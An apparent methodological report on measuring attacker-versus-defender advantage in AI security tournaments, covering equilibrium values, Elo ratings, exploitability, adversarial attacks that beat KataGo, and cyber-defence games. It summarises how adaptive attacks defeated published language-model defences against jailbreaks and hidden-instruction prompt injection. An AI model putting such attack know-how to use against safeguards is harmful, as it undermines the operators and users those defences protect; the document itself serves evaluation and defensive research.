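The tie does mean that no member of the group is best against all of the others' likely opponents. Marris and colleagues found that four language models tied for first on LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at generating code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising and GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle, while Llama 3.1 405B did well in a mixed category. The researchers had changed the game to reward tasks for separating the models instead of for being difficult. This avoids the excessive weight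 on hard tasks that Lanctot and colleagues criticised.

A tie-break should reflect how someone will use the entrants. For example, a company that can run only one defender should compare worst cases, and D2's (60%) is better than D1's (90%). The entrants' shares of the mix are the wrong measure, because A2 has a larger share than A1 despite a lower average, and adding a clone of an entrant halves its share without making it any worse.

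Some versions of the method also produce fewer ties. The Nash equilibrium that Liu and colleagues selected ranked the leading models separately, while their coarse correlated equilibrium tied three for first place. Before they added duplicates, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving one or two places.

### Opponents who do not play an equilibrium

Real attackers may not know the results table, and may use whatever method is cheapest or most familiar. Even opponents that learn may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that common learning processes often cycle or behave chaotically instead, which is their main argument for α-Rank.

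In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium value remains useful as a guarantee. If attackers use A1 in a share x of matches and defenders use D1 in a share y, the attack success rate in the invented table is

0.48 + (x − 0.4)(y − 0.3)

When y is 0.3, the second term is zero, so the defenders allow 48% whether the attackers are experts or choose at random. Some learning processes approach a coarse correlated equilibrium when the results are averaged over time, and in a zero-sum game this equilibrium has the same value as the Nash equilibrium. The average result can then be close to 48% even if neither side's behaviour ever settles.

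Small mistakes do not change the success rate much either. In a logit equilibrium, each side usually chooses the better option but sometimes the worse one, and a parameter called the temperature sets how often. Both sides choose at random when the temperature is very high and make no mistakes as it approaches zero. In the invented table, the success rate stays between about 48% and 50% at every temperature. Logit equilibria also respond smoothly to small changes in the results, but the standard ones are not clone-invariant. Liu and colleagues lower the temperature towards zero and use a modified entropy that counts clones as one strategy. With ordinary entropy, duplicate prompts changed their rankings.

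When opponents are predictable, an operator who plays the equilibrium mix for its guarantee may let more attacks succeed than necessary. If 90% of real attacks use A1, always running D2 allows only 33% of attacks to succeed, while the equilibrium mix still allows 48%. An organiser with good data on actual attacks should therefore weight the table by those frequencies and report the equilibrium value beside the result. If attackers switch to A2, 60% of their attacks will succeed against an operator who always runs D2.

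## Opponents that adapt or have not yet entered

Ratings and equilibrium values both summarise results against the opponents who entered. Neither predicts how an attacker will do after studying a defender for a month, or how well a kind of attack that nobody submitted would work. In Go, network defence and the protection of language models, researchers have trained new opponents against systems that had done well against existing ones, and many of those systems then lost badly.

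### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the equilibrium value an opponent can get by playing a best response to it. In the invented table, D2 alone concedes 60% to its best response, A2, while the equilibrium mix concedes 48%, so D2's exploitability is 12 points. The same calculation gives 42 points for D1 alone and 18 for an attacker that always uses A1.

The equilibrium mix has an exploitability of zero only against the attackers in the table. Suppose the defenders run D1 30% of the time and D2 70% when a new specialist attacker, A3, enters. A3 beats D2 90% of the time and never beats D1, so it succeeds in 0.7 × 90% = 63% of its matches, 15 points more than the mix allowed the original attackers. Adding A3 to the table raises the equilibrium value to 54%, so the old mix now has an exploitability of nine points.

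A strategy's exploitability depends on how well the best possible opponent does against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) points out that researchers can calculate this exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. In large games, they must train an opponent and measure how often it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

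### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues looked for such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attackers trained against frozen copies of KataGo, facing stronger versions as they improved. They could query its neural network but not look inside it.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, choosing each move without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

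Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a second attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the corrected program when that program played without search. When the corrected program examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. Against the original program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Training this attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

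Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. A 97.3% success rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would put the attacker above KataGo and far above any human.

The cycle involving KataGo links a very strong player to a very weak one, whereas the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues describes cycles among strategies of similar strength. That picture has few cycles near the top, where KataGo is by human standards, but it does not rule out this one. A study that samples reasonable players would be unlikely to include the attacker, and a tournament organiser would probably have dismissed it after seeing it lose to amateurs. People had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

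Without further training, the second attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. As with the replayed attacks in Security Arena, these rates understate the weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the method to beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

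### Attempts to repair the Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against a network that examined 4,096 positions per move.

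Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One was a nine-round contest in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness. The table gives attackers' success rates, with the number of positions the defender examined per move where this is known:

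| Repair | Attacker from before the repair | Attacker trained against the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that all four repairs had worked. The columns differ in the amount of search, but more search makes the defender harder to beat, so this difference does not explain the higher rates on the right.

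More training on ring positions did not solve the problem. A new attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, it won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker, which used a larger ring, then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which needlessly gave away two stones and lost as a result. The attack that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 positions but worked less well against deeper search.

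After the repairs, finding a new attack took more compute but was still possible. When the nine rounds were over, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games at 512 positions, using less than 5% of the defender's compute, but only 4% at 4,096. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders against them.

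*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that *ResTNet*, a later network that combines two architectures, cut the known ring attacker's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future research, and ResTNet has not yet been tested against an attacker trained to beat it. Earlier repairs also did well against the known attacker, so the improvement is weak evidence of how ResTNet would do in such a test.

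### Self-play that runs in circles

Self-play works well when results are transitive, because a version that beats its predecessor is then stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to whatever beats its current choice goes from rock to paper, to scissors, and back to rock. If each choice beats the previous one 90% of the time, an organiser who compares only successive versions will record a gain of 382 Elo points at each step. After three steps, the learner will have returned to rock with a recorded gain of 1,146 points.

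Training attackers and defenders in turn can have the same result, because their best responses to each other may follow a four-step cycle like the one in the invented table. Whichever side has just adapted then appears to be ahead.

Training against a mix of earlier opponents, instead of only the latest one, can prevent such circles. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each side plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past choices, and in two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues cite such guarantees for idealised self-play as a reason people might have expected KataGo to be hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo explored too little because it only played against an opponent that chose moves the same way.

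An organiser can tell progress from cycling by playing each new version against all earlier opponents. Tseng and colleagues did this for their nine rounds. With enough search, each repaired defender usually beat all earlier attackers, and each attacker tended to beat the earlier defenders. The contest was therefore closer to steady progress than to cycling.

Net advantage is hard to interpret even when results contain no cycles. Suppose ten defenders and ten attackers enter alternately, starting with a defender, and each newcomer always beats every earlier opponent. The average attack success rate is 55%, and the equilibrium value is 100% because the last attacker beats every defender. If an eleventh defender enters, the average falls to 50% and the equilibrium value falls to 0%. The equilibrium value depends entirely on which side entered last, while the average barely changes.

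### The double-oracle method

The double-oracle method combines equilibrium calculations with a search for new opponents. An oracle, in this sense, is any procedure that returns a best response. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a few attackers and defenders and fill in their results table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium mix for each side.
3. Search for the best attacker against the defenders' mix and the best defender against the attackers' mix, including strategies that are not in the table.
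4. Add each newcomer that does better than its side's current mix, fill in the new cells and return to step 2. If neither newcomer does better, stop.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) cites a 2003 proof that this process reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the best responses are exact. The invented table shows how it works, starting with only A1 and D1:

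| Round | Attackers | Defenders | Equilibrium value so far | Best attack on the defenders' mix | Best defence against the attackers' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 90% | 90% (A1) | 30% (D2) |
| 2 | A1 | D1, D2 | 30% | 60% (A2) | 30% (D2) |
| 3 | A1, A2 | D1, D2 | 48% | 48% | 48% |

Attack appears to have the advantage at first, then defence, and then the two appear almost even, although no system in the table has changed. The last two columns are more reliable than the value so far. The defenders can hold attackers to the rate in the fifth column and the attackers can guarantee the rate in the sixth, so the value of the full game must lie between them. That range is 30% to 90% in the first round and 30% to 60% in the second.

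### Trained best responses and AlphaStar's league

No program can search every possible attacker on a computer network, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in the double-oracle method, and *CyGym* (2025) describes PSRO as a generalisation of that method.

This change removes the guarantee. Suppose the attackers' search fails to find A2 in the second round of the invented example. The best known attack on D2 is then A1, at 30%, and the best defence against A1 also gives 30%. Both ends of the range are now 30%, so the algorithm stops and the organiser reports a strong advantage for defence, although the true value is 48%.

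*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) calls the result an "empirical equilibrium" for this reason. In its game, the attackers' best response is exact, but only among a finite library of policies, and the other side's search is approximate. The algorithm stops when a new policy for that other side no longer lowers the equilibrium value by more than a set amount. This rule is practical, but the value can also stop falling because the search is stuck. The paper identifies one certain case. A response that brings the value to zero must be a true best response, because the value cannot go any lower.

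The best-known case of training against a growing population is AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed to play *StarCraft II*. In its 2019 version, the main agents trained against a league of current and frozen earlier agents, playing more often against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league, and copies of them stayed in the league as future opponents. The league resembles PSRO, but AlphaStar chose training opponents by win rate instead of solving for an equilibrium in each round. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

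Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues and PSRO may be more robust than self-play but require more computation. Tseng and colleagues propose using PSRO in Go to discover strategies like the ring attack and train against them. However, a league contains only the exploiters found during its training.

### Equilibrium searches in cyber defence

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applies the double-oracle method to defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Training a new best response in every round takes a long time, so the paper adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. It also extends the method to use several response oracles, so an organiser can evaluate different ways of training defenders within one framework.

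*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports results for a framework of this kind from BAE Systems. The framework produces a group of defenders whose weights come from an equilibrium. In CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier edition of the network-defence benchmark, the defenders' exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, another simulator, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The sizes of these reductions can't be compared because the two simulators score matches on different scales.

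Miles treats an estimated exploitability of zero or less as the desired outcome, because the attacker could not find a better response. But true exploitability cannot be negative, since the attacker can always keep its current strategy. An estimate of −12.50 means the search produced an attacker worse than the existing one. The defenders may have become very strong, or the search may have failed.

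These figures also don't show which side is ahead. Miles measures the attacker's gain relative to its current strategy, not relative to the equilibrium value. In the invented table, an attacker that uses A1 against D2 can gain 30 points by switching to A2. Once it has switched, it can gain nothing more, so exploitability on this definition falls from 30 points to zero, even though the defender has not changed and the attack success rate has doubled.

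To fill in the table with fewer simulations, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predict the others from earlier results. They define the exploitability of a pair of mixes as the larger of the two sides' gains from switching, scaled from 0 to 1.

They first tested the method on synthetic games, where they could calculate the true exploitability. Over 12 rounds, as each side grew from 3 strategies to 14, exploitability fell from 0.262 to 0.024 in one game. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers between battlefields, it fell from 0.525 to 0.082. Simulating every pairing took about three times as many runs and ended at 0.036 in the first game and 0.045 in Blotto. The shortcut did not measurably increase exploitability in the first game but left a larger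 error in Blotto. Blotto's equilibrium used 12 of the 21 strategies on each side, so 360 of the 441 pairings mattered, compared with 80 in the first game.

On two cyber-defence simulators, the method found the least exploitable mixes when the simulation budget was smallest. Lanier and colleagues could measure exploitability only against a fixed pool of six or seven policies per side. A low figure shows the method solved the game among those policies, but a new attacker could still do much better. The measure also covers both sides' gains, so a fall means the mixes are closer to equilibrium, whichever side benefited.

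Studies that adapt only the attacker show a clearer change in scores. Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 by hand, so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. The average score of KEEP, one of the two reference defenders, dropped from −187 to −1,116. The other, H-MARL Expert, dropped from −136 to −843. Both lost about six times as many points as before, so the balance appeared to shift sharply towards the attacker, but H-MARL Expert remained the better defender.

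In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write new attack strategies using feedback from matches against fixed defenders. Compared with the default attacker, the resulting attacker worsened the scores of four CAGE Challenge 4 defenders by an average of 628%, making their losses roughly seven times as large. On another simulator, CyberWheel, it cut the defender's reward by more than 99%. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) also found that trained defenders did significantly worse against a trained attacker.

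The defenders in these contests had no chance to respond, so the results show how much the original scores depended on a weak attacker, but not whether attackers would stay that far ahead. Rice and colleagues' hand-made changes had nearly as large an effect as the trained attacker, which suggests that the default attacker was easy to improve on.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

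Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before they tested language models. The 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference hosted an early tournament with separate roles for attackers and defenders. Some teams submitted programs that altered images to make a classifier mislabel them, others submitted classifiers designed to resist such changes, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. The winning defence removed suspicious changes from an image before classifying it. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% with an attack adapted to it. Their attack could use the defence's internal details, which the competition's attackers did not have, so the two results apply to different threats.

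*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found a similar gap in 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

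Two of the defences make the user's task more prominent, so the model is less likely to follow instructions hidden in other text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Relative to a 50% success rate, the net advantage shifts from as much as 49 points for defence to at least 45 points for attack. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

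Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. They used different tests for different defences and warn that the success rates may not be comparable. The results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-perfect protection, but they don't show how the 12 defences rank or how often a typical attacker would succeed.

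### Keeping part of the budget for a new search

An organiser should reserve some matches for training or designing new attackers against the top defenders. Suppose a tournament has five attackers, five defenders and 5,000 matches. Reserving 1,000 reduces each cell from 200 matches to 160, which widens its margin of error only from about seven points to eight. The organiser could then run two separate searches of 200 matches each against each of the top two defenders, and use the last 200 matches to test the best attacker found against each. These final matches have to be new, because reusing the search results would favour attackers that got lucky.

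Each defender needs its own search for strong attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of one attack method against six defences for game-playing and control agents. The strongest 5% of versions against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An attacker that defeated the second-ranked defender may therefore be a poor test of the top-ranked one.

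The searches should also have different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found KataGo's two-stone weakness by starting from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack. If people are likely to attack the system in practice, some of the budget should go to human attackers. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, and the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

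The test conditions should match those in which people will use the defender. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) gave two simple defence programs the same ransomware attack in three log formats. Both programs detected all five stages in every format, but in one format the first program traced only three stages to the right process or machine, while the second traced all five. A search in either of the other formats would have missed this difference.

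If a search finds a successful attacker, the organiser can add it to the results table and recalculate the equilibrium value. Adding an attacker can never lower that value, so an organiser who wants to measure net advantage should give the defenders a comparable chance to respond, or publish the values from before and after the search.

A failed search is harder to interpret. If the best attacker found loses all 100 of its test matches, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. That interval applies only to this attacker, not to attackers the search never tried. In the nine-round Go contest, the attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did rather poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. An organiser who stopped at one of those rounds could have concluded that the defender was safe, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders. Tseng and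 colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

A failed search does not prove that no attack works, so the organiser should report it as a limited result, with the number of searches, how many matches and how much computing each one used, what the attackers could see, and the best success rate they reached. For example, if the organiser reports that two searches of 200 matches each found no attack that worked, readers can compare that effort with what they expect from a real attacker.

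## Choosing and reporting a measure of net advantage

Depending on the measure, the invented table shows defence ahead, attack ahead, or neither. An organiser therefore has to decide what the result will be used for before choosing a measure.

### Matching the measure to the question

An attack success rate estimates how likely attacks are to succeed under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by what counts as success, how often each attack goal occurs, and what resources and information the attacker has. If two tournaments differ in any of these, their success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the standard treatment by three-year survival, which would be unfair however many patients were in the trial.

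| Question | Measure | Answer for the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| How often will a known mix of attacks succeed? | Average success rate, weighted by that mix | 50% if all four pairings are equally common |
| Has either side gained ground within a fixed field? | Mean attacker rating minus mean defender rating | 0 or +16 Elo points, depending on the fitting method |
| What happens if both sides choose strategically and neither sees the other's choice? | Equilibrium value | 48% |
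| How badly can a defender do if it has to commit first? | Highest success rate against it | 60% for D2, 90% for D1 |
| How well can an attacker do if it has to commit first? | Lowest success rate it can be held to | 30% for A1, 20% for A2 |
| Where is a defender weak? | Success rate for each scenario | No single number |

The average is the only one of these measures that doesn't require a theory of how opponents behave, because the organiser already knows the mix of opponents. It remains correct when there are cycles and matchup effects. A rating gap is better for tracking change, because it can combine results from different pairings and still shows improvement when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

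Even a good single number is of little use for finding weaknesses. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of AI attackers and defenders on simulated company networks, found that how much a defender helped depended on the scenario and on the quality of its actions. The organiser should therefore publish results for each scenario without averaging them into scores for broader skills. Plomecka and colleagues averaged results from the games in Game Arena into scores for six skills, such as planning and spatial reasoning, using 15 researchers' ratings of how much each game relies on each skill. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on planning, even though it lost all eight of their matches at chess, the game that the researchers rated as relying most on planning.

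### Why the measures disagree

None of the answers for the invented table is a calculation error. Four of them are averages of the same four success rates with different weights:

| Measure | A1 against D1 (90%) | A1 against D2 (30%) | A2 against D1 (20%) | A2 against D2 (60%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Equilibrium value | 12% | 28% | 18% | 42% | 48% |
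| Defender commits first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Attacker commits first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The attackers' best pairing, A1 against D1, gets a quarter of the weight in the simple average but only 12% at equilibrium, because defenders who know the table rarely use D1. If one side has to commit first, the net advantage is the value in a single cell of the table.

The two rating gaps differ because averaging log-odds gives extra influence to the 90% cell, while maximum likelihood matches the number of wins.

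The disagreement over which side leads could be noise. With 100 matches per cell, the 95% margins are about 4 percentage points for the average, 5 for the equilibrium value and 44 Elo points for the gap in log-odds, so all three measures are compatible with an even contest. The difference between 30% and 60% is much too large to be noise, and it comes entirely from which side has to choose first.

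### The case for a single number

People often need tournament results to make a single decision, such as whether to release a coding assistant or which defender to buy. A table of 22 attackers and 21 defenders has 462 cells, and two people who read it honestly could reach opposite conclusions. If the organiser names one measure before the tournament, nobody can pick the most flattering cells afterwards.

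Ratings also reduce the number of matches needed, because a result against one opponent helps predict results against others. Game Arena's scheduler used this to run about 62% fewer matches than playing every scheduled pairing to its limit would have required. The models' usage fees came to $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million.

A mathematical argument also supports using Elo when its assumptions are false. Tang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the extra error Elo makes because it has to learn the ratings averages at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of matches. Playing four times as many matches halves this limit. The limit holds even if players' skills change or the results do not follow Elo's formula. They know of no general guarantee of this kind for multidimensional Elo. In their simulations, multidimensional Elo got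 much worse when skills changed and players mostly met opponents of similar strength, while Elo still did reasonably well.

One rating per competitor is usually enough to predict which of two competitors is more likely to win. It did so correctly for 71% to 93% of pairings in the nine games that Vadori and Savani studied.

This is a strong case for using ratings to get a rough ranking from few matches, but a weaker one for using them to measure net advantage. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo will come close to the best possible ratings, but even those are wrong by 25 percentage points in every cell of the invented table.

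### Checks to run before relying on one number

The number an organiser publishes should pass the checks that matter for its use. This table applies them to the invented results, assuming 100 matches per cell:

| Condition | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell measures the same thing | Apply one success rule and attempt limit, and have people re-mark a sample of each defender's matches | Depends on the records |
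| The stronger attacker does at least as well against every defender | Compare the rows cell by cell | Fails: A1 is better against D1 and worse against D2 |
| Ratings explain the results | Likelihood-ratio test or simulation | Fails: 112, against a threshold of 3.84 |
| The schedule does not drive the ratings | Refit with every pairing weighted equally | Passes: all pairings are the same size |
| No single entrant decides the answer | Leave out each entrant in turn | Fails: the average runs from 40% to 60% |
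| The order of moves does not matter | Compare the values when each side commits first | Fails: 30% and 60% |
| The result holds against new opponents | Train new attackers against the leading defenders | Not yet done |

An average for a known, fixed mix of opponents needs only the first check, but a ranking of attackers also needs the second. Tang and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to meet, Elo's ranking converges to the ranking by average win rate. That ranking is correct for any mix of opponents if each higher-ranked player does at least as well as every lower-ranked player against every opponent.

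Comparing rows is quick and needs no statistics. In the nine-cell Security Arena table, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first as an attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and GPT-5.4 third against every defender except Gemini, against which Gemini had two more successes than Opus in 105 battles. A single ranking of attackers therefore summarizes those pooled results fairly.

Predicting individual pairings also requires the third and fourth checks. The last three checks matter most for a claim that attackers in general are ahead, because that claim also covers systems that did not enter.

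### Weighting attackers by frequency and harm

A simple average treats every attacker as equally common and every success as equally harmful. Neither is likely to be true. If the organiser knows the frequencies, the expected success rate against a defender is

w₁ × (A1's success rate) + w₂ × (A2's success rate)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two attackers' shares of real attacks. Suppose A1 accounts for 80% of attacks. D1 then lets 76% succeed and D2 only 36%, so D2 looks like the obvious choice.

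Suppose a successful attack by A1 costs $1,000 and one by A2 costs $10,000. Multiplying each term by its cost gives an expected loss per attack of $1,120 with D1 and $1,440 with D2. D1 is now the better choice, even though it lets through more than twice as many attacks. The expected losses are equal when a successful attack by A2 costs six times as much as one by A1. An organiser who isn't sure of the costs can publish this break-even ratio and let readers apply their own estimates.

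Lanctot and colleagues argue that the evaluator should set such weights instead of leaving them to the method. Under Nash averaging, an organiser cannot give a common attack more influence by entering it twice. This helps when entrants might submit many copies of the same entry, but it is a drawback when the organiser has good data about real attacks.

Good data for setting the weights are hard to get. Incident records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so weights based on them will favour conspicuous methods. An attacker's label may also be a poor guide to which real attacks it represents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that its attackers were told to be stealthy but scanned ports and guessed passwords so noisily that the defender spotted them easily. The paper concludes that its results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. Giving those attackers the weight of real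 stealthy intruders would carry that error into the net advantage.

Attack frequencies also depend on which defence operators use. With equal costs, D2 is better than D1 when A1 makes up more than 40% of attacks. But if operators switch to D2, attackers have a reason to switch to A2. The organiser should therefore state the period that the weights describe.

### When a change of entrants looks like progress

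If D1 withdraws from the invented tournament, the average attack success rate falls from 50% to 45%. A journalist could report that AI defence had improved, although D2 has not changed. The average can also stay level while both sides improve. 机器之心 describes CyberArena's score as a relative measure of strength, similar to Elo. Because the score is relative, it cannot reach a ceiling as scores on a fixed set of problems can, but it also cannot show how much the whole field has changed.

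A small set of fixed reference opponents solves much of this problem. The organiser saves a few attackers and defenders, enters the same versions in every edition, and has every newcomer play them. Suppose A1, A2, D1 and D2 are the references, and one new attacker and one new defender join the next edition:

| | Reference defenders | New defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference attackers** | 50% | 25% |
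| **New attacker** | 60% | 30% |

The average attack success rate over all nine pairings is 44%, six points lower than before, which suggests only that defence has improved. The table shows that attack has improved too, since the new attacker does better than its predecessors against the old defenders. Defence has improved more, and the new attacker succeeds 30% of the time against the new defender.

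The upper left cell also serves as a check on the tournament itself, because reference attackers should succeed against reference defenders about as often as they did in the last edition. With 100 matches per pairing in each edition, the difference between editions has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A larger change suggests that the judge, the servers or the surrounding software has changed, and the organiser should find the cause before interpreting any other difference as progress.

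### What reference opponents can and cannot hold still

In Game Arena, the choice of reference strongly affects how a model's rating changes between releases. Between the first release and November 2026, 16 models joined. Grok 4.20 Reasoning stayed at 106 points with the average of the 15 unchanged models, including Grok, held fixed. If the organisers had instead set the weakest model to zero in each release, Grok would have appeared to drop from 106 points to 29, because the weakest model in the later release was stronger than the weakest in the first.

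Individual ratings can move even when the average is held fixed. GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points and GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19, although neither model had changed. The two 95% intervals for GPT-5.5 don't overlap, so its fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It probably fell because its opponents changed, since a single rating averages a model's results over whichever opponents it meets. The ranking was more stable, with only two of the 105 pairs of unchanged models swapping places. Because an unchanged model's rating can shift by 20 points or more, a new model's 20-point lead over a reference model is weak evidence of progress, while a 100-point lead is much stronger evidence.

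Software can affect ratings more than new opponents do. When the organisers re-ran eight other models with updated software around them, the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining the most. A reference opponent therefore has to include the software, instructions and settings as well as the model. It should also start each match in the same state. Shen and colleagues clear their attacker's memory of earlier strategies before each new pairing, so that the order of play doesn't affect the comparison.

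The reference attackers and defenders should range from weak to strong. Shen and colleagues included a defence that does almost nothing. If the attacker fails even against that defence, as it did on one of their target chatbots, the target is too hard for the attacker, and a 0% success rate is no reason to credit the stronger defences. At least two reference attackers and two reference defenders are needed, because a newcomer's result against a single opponent may reflect a matchup effect.

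References have to remain available, which is a reason to prefer models whose weights the organiser can store. Game Arena stopped scheduling matches for six models in early October 2026, and four models added later never played any of them. References can also become easy to beat if developers train against them, so keeping one or two private is sensible.

When fitting ratings, the organiser should fix the average rating of all the references together, not of each role separately, so that the gap between the roles can still change.

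### A model report

Suppose the invented tournament had 100 matches per pairing, and attackers had to steal a secret string from a server. A short report could read as follows:

> Two attackers (A1 and A2) and two defenders (D1 and D2) played 100 matches in each of the four pairings. An attacker won if it stole the defender's secret string within 20 minutes. A program checked every result, and no matches were excluded. The results do not show that either side is ahead. Attackers won 50% of all matches (95% interval 46% to 54%), and would win about 48% (43% to 53%) if both sides chose strategically without seeing each other's choice. A1 won 90% of its matches against D1 and 30% against D2, while A2 won 20% against D1 and 60% against D2. Because results depend so strongly on the pairing, one rating per entrant does not fit them, and this report gives none. An operator who can run only one defender,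 and expects attackers to find the better attack, should choose D2. Attackers would then win about 60% of the time (50% to 69%), compared with 90% against D1 (83% to 94%). Leaving out any one entrant moves the overall average to between 40% and 60%. Nobody trained new attackers against these defenders, so attackers that adapt could succeed more often. The match records and rules are public.

For a larger tournament, the report would put the results table in an appendix, add success rates for each kind of weakness and include the reference opponents' results from the previous edition. The report leaves out the Elo gap because no reader needs it to make a decision, and because two reasonable methods of calculating it give different answers.

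### Warning signs in published claims

- The two sides' figures count different events. Balassone and colleagues compared how often defenders repaired at least one weakness with how often attackers gained a foothold. Defenders began with full control of their own machine, while attackers had only its network address.
- A defender gets credit for an attacker's failure. Under the strictest definition in the same study, which requires that no intruder got in, a repair can count as a complete defence even if the attacker never found a weakness to exploit.
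- The publisher has a stake in the answer. Two of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which publishes the agent software used in the matches, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of this kind. In its favour, the team fixed its statistical plan before collecting data and reported the stricter definitions that removed the defenders' lead.
- The claim gives a success rate without the number of attempts, the time limit or the rule for a win.
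- A defence scores 0% or 100%, and nothing shows that the test could have produced another result.
- Net advantage changed between two editions with different entrants, and no reference opponents played in both.
- The attackers and defenders have the same average rating because the organiser set both averages to the same number.
- The claim applies to AI attackers in general, but the same model played every role or all the attackers shared one method.
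- The organiser publishes a ranking and a net advantage but not the results table, so nobody else can try different weights or look for matchup effects.
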